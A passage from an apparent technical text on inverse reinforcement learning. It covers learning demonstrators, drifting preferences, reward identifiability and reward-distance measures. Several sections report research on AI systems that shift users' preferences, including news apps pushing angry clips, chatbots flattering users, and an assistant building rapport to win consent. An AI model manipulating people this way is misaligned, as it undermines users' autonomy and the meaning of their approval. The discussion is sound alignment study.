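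### Many snapshots or a few long records

More data would reduce the need for a short horizon, but most available data cover only short periods. Steinhardt and Evans observe that internet services hold brief records of very large numbers of people, while hardly anyone has followed one person closely for years, both online and offline. Economists call long records of the same people panel data, and samples of different people at different times repeated cross-sections.

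Cross-sectional data, which don't track the same people over time, make it hard to infer what individuals are doing. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of polls in which a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech. Perhaps 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6 per cent did and 4 per cent switched away. Plans raise the same problem. If 70 out of 100 students are studying on a given day, 70 may love studying and the other 30 hate it, or all 100 may be following the same plan and 30 may have already passed the exam. If new students keep arriving, the figure could stay at 70 under either explanation. An observer would have to follow individual students to find out which is right.

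Companies such as Facebook and Google have long records of individual users, but with systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia for a class. The company probably has a record of the reading, but is less likely to have one of the final exam or the internship that followed. Emails might fill some of the gaps. Without them, the record includes the studying but not its goal, so even a learner with an unlimited horizon could infer that this person reads course notes for pleasure.

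Following a few people closely would fill more of the gaps, but the learner would then have to assume that everyone else resembles them. It would also have to allow for any change in their preferences over the years of recording.

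## A reward that does not change

Following a few people for years would show a learner more of their plans, but most IRL algorithms would treat a choice from the first year and a choice from the last as evidence about the same reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spell out what this requires. The demonstrator in their model has one reward and follows a stationary policy, which doesn't change over time or depend on what the demonstrator did or saw earlier. The probability of the whole record under a candidate reward R is then a product with one factor for each action:

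P(record | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R)

Each new action adds a factor, so the learner usually becomes more certain of one reward as the record gets longer. The order of the factors makes no difference. Suppose a man eats meat at 300 dinners, then gives it up and eats vegetarian food at the next 100. The record has 200 more meat dinners than vegetarian ones, so the Boltzmann learner from the cake example ends with odds of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷ to 1, that he prefers meat. He would have to eat another 200 vegetarian dinners to bring the odds back to even.

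The 2004 algorithm makes the same assumption. Abbeel and Ng consider only stationary policies and fit one set of weights to the whole recording. This was safe for a two-minute drive because the driver already knew how to drive, had chosen a style before setting off, and was unlikely to change it on the way. The algorithm also worked from a finished recording, so nothing it learned could affect what the driver wanted. But over years, people learn and their tastes change, and a machine that acts on their preferences may alter those preferences.

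### Demonstrators who are still learning

A listener may not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. Giles and Chan (2020) give this example in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* of a demonstrator whose behaviour changes although the underlying reward does not. Their method simulates a copy of the demonstrator for each candidate reward. After each recorded trajectory, it calculates how likely each copy was to behave that way and updates the probability of the corresponding reward. Each copy then learns from the trajectory as if it had received the rewards its candidate implies. The method can therefore attribute an early mistake to the demonstrator's inexperience.

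A beginner can reveal more than an expert. In one of their examples, button A delivers an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana otherwise, and button B does the reverse. If ε is 0.5, the buttons do the same thing. A demonstrator who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer learns nothing from the presses. Suppose a demonstrator who doesn't know this presses a button at random and gets an apple. One who prefers apples will then tend to press the same button again, and one who prefers bananas will tend to try the other. The second press reveals the preference because the demonstrator wrongly attributes the fruit to the choice of button. When ε is small, the demonstrator who understands the buttons is more informative.

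Giles and Chan also ran 150 trials on a grid of 25 cells, with one hole and two cells that carried rewards. The 25 candidate rewards started out equally likely, at 4 per cent each. The demonstrator who was still learning could be more informative than the stationary one when their choices were noisy, but the stationary one was more informative when they chose more reliably.

The learner had to know which kind of demonstrator it was watching. When it wrongly assumed that a learning demonstrator was stationary, it gave the true reward a probability of just over 4 per cent after 181 trajectories. Wrongly assuming that a stationary demonstrator was learning was about as harmful. Errors in the details of the learning process usually did less harm. For one demonstrator, the learner still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent over most of the range of a parameter that controls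 how the demonstrator updates its estimates.

The earliest trajectories misled the mistaken learner most, and Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before recording starts. Practice is easy to arrange for a robot task, but people make many important choices, such as picking a first career, without practice. These experiments also used programs with known rewards and ways of learning as demonstrators. But a person's way of learning is part of the planner that Mindermann and Armstrong showed we can't infer from behaviour alone.

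### What an observer can be sure of

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from a demonstrator who starts out making mistakes. The demonstrator receives rewards from one fixed function, R\*, but the observer sees only states and actions. The paper considers two assumptions about how the demonstrator improves.

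Under the weaker assumption, called no-regret learning, the demonstrator's average loss compared with always acting optimally shrinks towards zero. If there is only one state, the condition is

T·R\*(best action) − [R\*(a₁) + … + R\*(a_T)] ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T, the number of choices. For example, if f(T) is √T, the demonstrator loses at most 10 in total over 100 choices and 100 over 10,000, so the average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

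An observer can then find good actions by guessing that whatever the demonstrator did last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the demonstrator did. With several states, the observer does this separately in each state, and the total extra loss is at most the number of states.

However, the observer can't count on learning anything else about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a demonstrator who always takes the same action. A man who orders coffee every day might value coffee at 1 and every other drink at 0, or he might value all the drinks equally. Ordering coffee every day has no regret under either reward, so no method can have a small error under both. A machine that knows only his favourite action can bring him coffee, but it can't choose a substitute when the café runs out.

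The stronger assumption is that the demonstrator's reward estimates converge on the true rewards, and that the demonstrator chooses with Boltzmann noise based on these estimates. An observer who knows β can then infer differences in reward from how often the demonstrator chooses each option, as in the earlier example of a person who picks A over B 73 per cent of the time.

For example, a viewer might like thrillers 1 unit more than comedies, with β at 1. She picks evenly between them for her first 20 films, while she is finding this out, and picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time after that. If her choices match these percentages exactly, the observer infers no preference after 20 films, a difference of 0.78 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. The observer still counts her early choices, but they affect the estimate less as she watches more films.

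Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in any option's reward after n of N choices is at most

(1/κ) · [(2/β) · √(2 log(2|A|N/δ)/n) + f(n)/n]

Here |A| is the number of options, f(n) is an upper bound on the sum of the demonstrator's own errors so far, and κ is the smallest probability of any option, either in the record or under the true reward. The first term in the brackets comes from the limited record and the second from the demonstrator's ignorance. For the viewer after 1,000 films, with δ at 0.05, the first term alone contributes about 1.1, which is larger than the preference being measured. The guarantee therefore describes the long run and is of little use for a record of this size. It is weaker still when people seldom choose some options, and it doesn't apply until they have tried every option at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues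 leave open whether a tighter bound is possible.

Under either assumption, the demonstrator eventually learns what is good for them. A man who decides at twenty that he hates the sea and never goes back may violate both, because he might never find out if he was wrong.

It is also hard to tell learning from a change of taste. If a woman tries jazz for a month and then listens to little else, she may have discovered that she always would have liked it, or the month may have given her the taste. Her playlist is the same either way, but her earlier choices were mistakes if she made a discovery and right for her at the time if her taste changed.

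### Preferences that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary with time. They applied their method to recordings of mice exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice could find water at one end point. Another ten had not been deprived of water and had none in the maze. All the mice could move freely between the maze and their home for seven hours.

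Allowing a separate reward for every place at every moment would leave far too much to infer. Ashwood and colleagues therefore build the reward from a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place a fixed value:

r_t(s) = α₁,t·u₁(s) + α₂,t·u₂(s) + … + α_K,t·u_K(s)

Here u₁ to u_K are the maps, and the weights α set how much each map matters at time t. One map might have a high value at the water and another at home. In a test on a simulated grid of 25 cells over 50 time steps, using two maps reduced the number of unknowns from 1,250 to 150.

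Ashwood and colleagues also assume that the weights change slowly. Each weight equals its previous value plus a random change whose typical size is σ. If σ is zero, the weights are fixed, and if it is very large, the learner can fit a new motive to each step. They tried a range of values and kept the one that best predicted runs they had set aside.

For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The water was the most rewarding place when they entered the maze, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded them for leaving home and moving around the maze. In both groups, the method predicted held-out runs much better than two methods with fixed rewards did.

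If the state included how thirsty a mouse was, a fixed reward could make water valuable only when the mouse was thirsty. This would work well for a robot with a battery gauge, but the observer of the mice had no measurements of thirst, fatigue or curiosity and had to use time as a proxy.

Ashwood and colleagues could do this because the mice repeated the same task many times. They selected about 200 similar runs for each group, so that the mice's goals would follow roughly the same course in every run, and fitted one set of changing weights to 80 per cent of them. They also left out about the first 25 runs of each animal, when it was still learning the maze. They say that the method needs more than a hundred trajectories, which an observer can't collect for a change that a person goes through only once, such as middle age.

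A learner that can observe only one person's life needs to see enough choices of the same kind before the preference changes. Estimating a Boltzmann preference of 1 to within about 0.45 either way takes roughly 100 choices, if β is known to be 1. Someone who chooses a lunch every day makes that many choices in just over three months, during which their taste in food may hardly change. People choose a career or a place to live far less often. Better methods can use evidence from related choices or from other people, but they then require assumptions about how those preferences change together.

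A simpler way to keep up with a changing reward is to give recent choices more weight. The algorithm in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) uses a constant step size, so new data don't lose influence over the estimate as the record grows. If a running average gives each new dinner a weight of 5 per cent, the 300 meat dinners together carry about 0.6 per cent of the weight after 100 vegetarian ones. But such an average never settles, because it depends mainly on a few dozen recent choices.

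Preferences may also change suddenly. The man who gave up meat may have done so overnight, but a learner designed for gradual change would infer that his preference shifted over weeks. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that sudden switches between goals fit several sets of animal behaviour better than smooth changes did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also models switches between goals, such as finding water and resting. It lets past actions influence the animal's current decisions, which drops the other half of Ramachandran and Amir's assumption.

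Letting the reward drift or jump makes the usual ambiguity worse. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that several rewards may fit the behaviour at every time step, instead of just once for the whole record. It narrows the choice by preferring explanations with few switches or with a small set of shared features. Earlier methods assumed a particular form of drift or a known number of periods with different rewards. These are reasonable ways to choose an explanation, but they won't fit someone whose preferences change often.

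Ashwood and colleagues also note that they can recover the rewards at each moment only up to a constant. The constant can differ between moments, so a learner may find out that a mouse prefers water to home now and home to water later, but not at which moment the mouse is better off.

### A machine that changes what people want

A recommender system can influence the tastes it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover this. It adds a set of cognitive states θ, which include anything that affects how a person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities become T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which describe how the machine's action a changes both the world and the person.

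The machine now needs a rule for which θ to use when it evaluates each event. For example, an invented news app shows a user either long articles or angry video clips each day. At first, an article is worth 2 to the user and a clip is worth 0. After one day of clips, an article is worth 0 and a clip is worth 3, and the user keeps these preferences as long as the clips continue. The app can show ten days of articles, which leaves the user's preferences unchanged, or ten days of clips, which changes them.

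| Policy | Judged by initial preferences | Judged each day by current preferences | Judged by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| Shift the user | 0 | **27** | **30** |

Under the initial preferences, leaving the user alone is better by 20. Under the current preferences, the first day of clips earns nothing, but the next nine earn 3 each, which more than makes up for it. Under the final preferences, all ten days of clips have positive reward. These numbers alone don't determine which policy the app should choose.

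Whether the app does better by shifting the user's preferences also depends on how far ahead it plans. If it judges each day by the user's preferences on that day and plans for n days, it gets a total reward of 3(n − 1) by shifting them and 2n by leaving them alone, so shifting is better only when n is more than 3. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems with two possible reward functions, influence is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon if the machine can get a higher average reward after the change than before it.

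Shortening the planning horizon does not reliably fix the problem, because clickbait may earn a click today and lose the user's trust tomorrow. An app that plans only one step ahead will choose the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. If the app judges outcomes by the user's final preferences, it gains from changing those preferences even with a horizon of one day.

The scores for current and final preferences also depend on comparing a 3 after the change with a 2 before it. If we halve all the shifted user's rewards and double β, the model predicts the same choices. But the totals for shifting the user fall to 13.5 and 15, and leaving the user alone scores highest under all three rules. The earlier and later versions of one person have no common reward scale, just as Ann and Ben had none.

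### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a machine whose user can change.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | Can make it worthwhile to shift the user |
| Final reward | Those the user ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the user starts with | Can lock them in, or make the user miserable later |
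| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping the user to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the machine must not alter how they develop | May leave the machine able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Still permits clickbait, and limits what the machine can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
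| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the result worse than doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A machine that optimizes a person's initial reward can still change that person's preferences. The initial reward looks like the safest choice because a machine that ignores later preferences seems to gain nothing by changing them, but Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A machine that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become one. This changes his preferences, and he comes to hate being a poet, but the machine will still encourage him to remain one.

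Updating the reward regularly may not help either. If the news app's user has already come to prefer clips, a new round of learning will pick up that preference and give the app fresh evidence for showing more of them. This is a difficulty for Spizzirri, who accepts that a fixed statement of values is often adequate for a limited tool, but argues that a capable, autonomous system needs one that keeps updating from the process it governs. Revision is surely better than a permanent copy of someone's preferences in one year, but a machine can influence the people who do the revising. Spizzirri's example is an assistant that has learned to ask for consent. If it builds enough emotional rapport with its users, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and their approval no longer means what it did when the assistant was trained.

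ParetoUD is meant to avoid choosing among the user's preferences. It allows only policies that every possible version of the user rates at least as highly as doing nothing, then picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In the news example, if doing nothing means leaving the user with articles, this rules out even a single day of clips, because the initial user rates that below doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues found that doing nothing was often the only policy left in their examples. Someone must also define doing nothing, which is hard for an assistant that people already rely on every day.

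These results come from very small examples, which prove that each objective can go wrong but not how often. The paper matches the objectives to existing systems only loosely. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time objective because users click according to their preferences at the time, and standard RLHF resembles the final one because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattery by chatbots as documented behaviour consistent with this. Both show that systems can exploit people's reactions, but a lasting change in what people want would be stronger evidence.

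### What the data cannot decide

Better statistics can help when a demonstrator is still learning or has tastes that drift. A more accurate model of learning keeps an observer from treating early mistakes as preferences, and more frequent data let the observer follow faster drift. But better statistics would not settle what a machine should optimize when its own actions change the person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every reward function and how its actions change them, and their eight objectives still conflict.

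Adding the user's preferences to the state doesn't resolve the disagreement. The machine can then predict exactly how the user will change, but it still needs to decide which preferences to use when judging the change. The right answer may also depend on facts that the rewards leave out. Suppose we keep the numbers from the news example but replace the articles with television and the clips with piano lessons, which a child dislikes at first and then comes to love. Many people would now want the machine to shift the child's preferences toward piano. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make influence seem helpful rather than manipulative.

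A possible reply is that people have preferences about how they change, and a machine could learn these too. Someone may want to acquire a taste for exercise but not for gambling. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't express such wishes directly and suggest extending it. This would help in many ordinary cases, but wishes about change can also change.

They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Parents and teachers influence children all the time, and we can often tell education from manipulation. But we do so partly by looking at the method of influence, such as whether the teacher lied or left room for the child to disagree. None of the eight objectives includes a separate test of the method.

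Even a change that the machine didn't cause can require such a judgement. Carroll and colleagues describe a user called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. There is a strong case for following the first request if she has merely given in to temptation, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, and for following the second if she has thought it over and decided that she was too strict. With a perfect record of her changing preferences, the assistant would know when she changed her mind, but it would still need to judge whether her earlier self had the right to forbid the later request.

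## Judging the result by how well the learned policy performs

Roboticists seldom had to decide which of a person's wishes should count, because they judged an IRL algorithm by the behaviour it produced. If the car drove as well as the driver, it didn't matter whether the learned reward was the driver's own. The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng gave for their 2004 algorithm is also about how well the learned policy performs, and its proof is short.

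### Why the guarantee does not need the right reward

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is w·μ(π), the weights times the policy's feature expectations. Suppose the learned policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then for any weights w that the demonstrator might have,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

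The left side is the difference between the two policies' values. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng scale the true weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1.

For example, a driver might score 7.00 for keeping right and 2.00 for keeping a safe distance, while the learned policy scores 6.97 and 2.04. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the two pairs of scores are √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 apart. However the driver weights the two features, the learned policy's total reward is within 0.05 of the driver's.

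The proof doesn't use the weights that the algorithm learned. Its w stands for the driver's real weights, which can take any permitted value. Abbeel and Ng could therefore say that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward. A program that copied the driver's steering without inferring any reward would have the same guarantee if its feature totals were as close to the driver's.

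The proof guarantees only that, for each possible w, at least one of the policies the loop has found does nearly as well as the driver. Which one does so depends on w. A designer who picks by inspection has to examine at most k + 1 policies, or 16 with the driving simulator's 15 features. The proof also compares the learned policy with the driver's in only one world. Feature expectations depend on the transition probabilities and the starting states, so a close match on one road doesn't guarantee a close match on another.

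### Four ways to score a learned reward

Researchers have mostly used four tests. In their grid experiment, Abbeel and Ng created a true reward and hid it from the learner. Each of the 64 regions had a one in ten chance of carrying a reward of random size. They then divided the total true reward the learned policy earned by the total the demonstrator earned.

A related score is the inverse learning error, which Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, describe as popular:

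ILE = sum over all states s of |V_E(s) − V_L(s)|

V_E(s) is the value of state s, under the true reward, for a demonstrator who acts optimally. V_L(s) is the state's value, also under the true reward, for an agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward. Bogert and Doshi used the score to study a robot that learns to sort onions by watching an expert while other objects in the scene produce misleading observations. On a small test grid, a learner that received the demonstrator's exact path had an error of zero. For a learner that attributed every observation to the demonstrator, the error grew rapidly with the number of distracting objects.

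| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in simulation | A known true reward | A wrong reward that leads to equally good behaviour |
| Inverse learning error | A known true reward | A wrong reward with the same best policy |
| Match to held-out behaviour, as with the taxi routes | More recordings of the same people | A wrong reward that predicts the same choices |
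| Inspection, as with the driving styles | Someone who recognises good behaviour | Faults that don't show in the situations inspected |

All four tests score what the reward leads an agent to do, usually in the world where the learner acquired it. The usual procedure is to train a policy on the learned reward and look at how it behaves, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They point out that a good reward can fail this test if the training algorithm doesn't optimise it successfully, and that a bad reward can pass if its faults make no difference in the test world.

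### The coffee in the east room

Suppose a robot watches a woman in a house with a hall and two rooms, east and west, each two steps from the hall. The coffee is always in the east room. Every morning she starts in the hall, walks to the coffee and stays there. The robot learns using two features, "next to the coffee" and "in the east room".

With a discount factor of 0.9, her discounted total for each feature is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. The two features have the same value in every state, so the 2004 algorithm gives them equal weights, about 0.71 each. The resulting policy walks to the east room and stays there. Its feature expectations match hers exactly, its inverse learning error is zero, it correctly predicts what she does on every held-out morning, and anyone who watches the robot will be satisfied. A learner that put all its weight on "in the east room" would do just as well on every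 test.

Then someone moves the coffee to the west room. If she wants only the coffee, going west is now worth 8.1 to her and going east is worth nothing. Under the equal weights, each room is worth about 5.7, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Under the weights that favour the east room, the robot goes east every morning, even though the coffee is no longer there.

More mornings in the original house would not have helped. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler case, in which an agent moves from A to B and may either like B or dislike A. Similarly, the woman might be avoiding the west room. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that ranks A first but C above B. The learner correctly goes to A when it can, but when A is out of reach it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

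An engineer can often accept this because a factory can keep its coffee in the east room, but a system that learns human values will keep encountering houses where the coffee is somewhere else.

A more capable robot can expose errors in the learned reward even if the house stays the same. Suppose the coffee maker can produce only two cups a day, and the woman drinks both. A reward of 1 per cup fits her behaviour perfectly, and a robot that can only operate the coffee maker will serve her well. Given the same reward, a robot that can also order from every café in town would bring her two hundred cups. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, expect higher performance to make surprising, unintended behaviour more likely. They add that a more competent agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. This is true when the learned reward marks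 those states as bad, but here it may not.

Two of the four tests also need a true reward to score against, and nobody has one for human values. Leike and colleagues note that Atari games come with a score, while tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not. The objective of those tasks exists only in the user's intentions. A researcher can write down a simulated agent's reward and check the learner's result against it, but has no such reward for the woman in the house.

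### What behaviour leaves open

Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless, because two rewards that differ only by a constant or by scale are equally good for most purposes. To tell how much is harmful, we need to know exactly which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same.

One important kind is potential shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

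R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the reward other than these additions or multiplying by a positive number may alter the best policy in some world.

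The extra rewards in the earlier café example were potential shaping, with a potential of 100 at the café and 0 everywhere else. They cancel only under the discount factor used to calculate them, which is why using the wrong discount factor did so much damage.

Cao and colleagues show how large this freedom is for a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Take any function v that gives each state a number. With a weight of 1 on randomness, the reward

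R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

produces exactly the observed policy π, and v is then how good each state is for the demonstrator. There is one such reward for every choice of v. With ten states, the observer can therefore choose ten numbers freely, and no amount of behaviour will contradict the choice.

Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this result as its starting point. If the woman in the hall turns east 95 per cent of the time and west 5 per cent, turning east earns −0.05 and turning west earns −3.0. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but it only describes her habits, so turning east still earns more when the coffee moves.

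The same paper proves that the log-policy reward is good enough for many purposes, because every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Exact recovery matters when either of these changes, or when someone wants to read the reward as a statement of what the person cares about, and value learning involves both situations.

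A perfect fit is also no evidence that the model of the demonstrator is right. According to the paper, every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has a reward that explains it in the maximum entropy model. For the woman who picks cake 73 per cent of the time but wants fruit, the reward that explains her choices favours cake.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what unlimited data of various kinds would leave undetermined about the reward function, assuming the learner's model of the data is correct.

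| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann noise of known strength | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
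| Comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, with the same noise | Only rewards for impossible steps |

A perfect demonstrator is among the least informative sources in the table, because their behavior shows which action is best but not how much worse the second-best action is. Someone who occasionally takes the second-best action reveals that difference. The source in the last row avoids this limitation only if people compare every possible fragment, including a single step against no step at all, and make errors in exactly the Boltzmann pattern. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

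The second row includes a way of changing the reward that potential shaping does not cover. When an action can have several results, the demonstrator's choices depend only on the average reward over them, so the rewards for individual results can change as long as the average stays the same. The earlier lottery ticket was an example.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom can make a learned reward badly wrong when the environment changes. Suppose a coffee machine delivers a cup nine times in ten. The woman's true reward is 10 for a cup and 0 for an empty tray, an average of 9. A learned reward of 0 for a cup and 90 for an empty tray also averages 9, so it predicts the same choices. If the machine wears out and works only half the time, pressing the button is worth 5 to her but 45 under the learned reward, so a robot with that reward would prefer the worn machine to the working one.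 In general, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average reward to any action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The result is less damaging if the reward may depend only on the present state and action, because the reward then cannot be divided among an action's possible outcomes. Nobody would deliberately choose a reward of 90 for an empty tray, and a preference for simple rewards would exclude it. But that preference, like Ng and Russell's rules of thumb, comes from the designer and not from the data.

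### One reward in several worlds

Moving the coffee can help the learner as well as expose its mistakes. If the robot also watches the woman in a house where the coffee is in the west room, her first walk to that room shows that she isn't after the east room. Skalse and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence. Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves uncertain, but most sources from a single environment leave much the same things uncertain.

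Cao and colleagues show that two worlds are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the actions have sufficiently different effects in them. There is one unknown per state in each world, the number v(s), and one equation for every combination of state and action. With ten states and three actions, that makes 30 equations for 20 unknowns. Two discount factors in the same world can also be enough, because a patient and an impatient person weigh an action's immediate reward differently against what follows. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three demonstrators.

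Observing someone act under a deadline can serve the same purpose as observing them in a second environment. Someone with ten steps left plans differently from someone with two, so each recording shows behavior under the same reward at several horizons. Cao and colleagues prove that such recordings can also determine a fixed reward up to a constant, if the observer knows what the final state is worth, every state is reachable at some common time, and the available actions are varied enough.

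These theorems assume exact knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two worlds are nearly alike, a small error in estimating how often the demonstrator takes an action can become a large error in the reward. The observer must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when they are unknown, in a toy problem with only two demonstrators. For every pair of discount factors it tried, the search found a reward that reproduced both demonstrators' behaviour. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

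People rarely act in two suitably different environments by chance, so the learner might do better to create them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* took this approach, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) developed it. The later paper divides a person's reward into a part θ that stays the same in every task, such as concern for health or the law, and a task-specific part R that is known to the learner. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ includes courtesy to other drivers. A car trained only on R may park neatly but block in the cars next to it.

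When the learner may choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state, it lets the person either stay or go to a reference state whose reward is fixed at 0. It then varies R, which raises or lowers the reward for staying. Suppose being in the coffee room is worth 0.3 to the woman, and the learner knows only that the figure lies between −1 and 1.

1. With no charge, she stays, so the room is worth at least 0.
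2. With a charge of 0.5, she leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5.
3. With a charge of 0.25, she stays, so it is worth at least 0.25.

Each answer halves the range, so after seven tasks its midpoint is within 0.01 of the truth. The learner can search all the states at once, so the number of tasks does not grow with the number of states. Because the charges come in known units, the method also finds the scale of the reward, which ordinary IRL cannot do.

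This is the most encouraging identification result for value learning, but it assumes that the person behaves optimally in every task. If the woman leaves by mistake in the first task, the learner concludes that the room is worth at most 0, and no later answer raises that estimate to 0.3. Repeating each task would protect against random slips, but not against a habit such as picking cake. The result also assumes that the charge adds to what she already feels about the room without changing those feelings. Someone who would keep a promise for nothing might resent an offer of money to keep it. A learner that investigates attitudes to war or bereavement can pose the tasks only as hypothetical questions.

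Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner doesn't choose. For each task, the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, containing the rewards that are still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. After each mistake, it discards about half of the ellipsoid and draws a new one around what is left. With 15 features, each new ellipsoid is at least 3 per cent smaller in volume than the last. The number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features.

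This guarantee suits value learning better than the 2004 one. It covers tasks that nobody demonstrated, and the learner can act well without ever identifying θ. However, it limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not how bad each one is. It also relies on the person to notice the mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable for parking, but less so for a harm that takes years to appear.

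### Distances between reward functions

If behaviour in one environment is a poor test of a reward, researchers could examine the reward itself. Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't work, because potential shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave and colleagues solved this with a measure called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which has two steps.

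The first step removes the shaping. EPIC replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls, but the average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Changing the scale of a reward has no effect on it.

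Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They used several methods to learn the reward from simulated data, then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. One method, adversarial IRL, trains a reward and a policy together. Reward totals closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
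|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to the true reward's values | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
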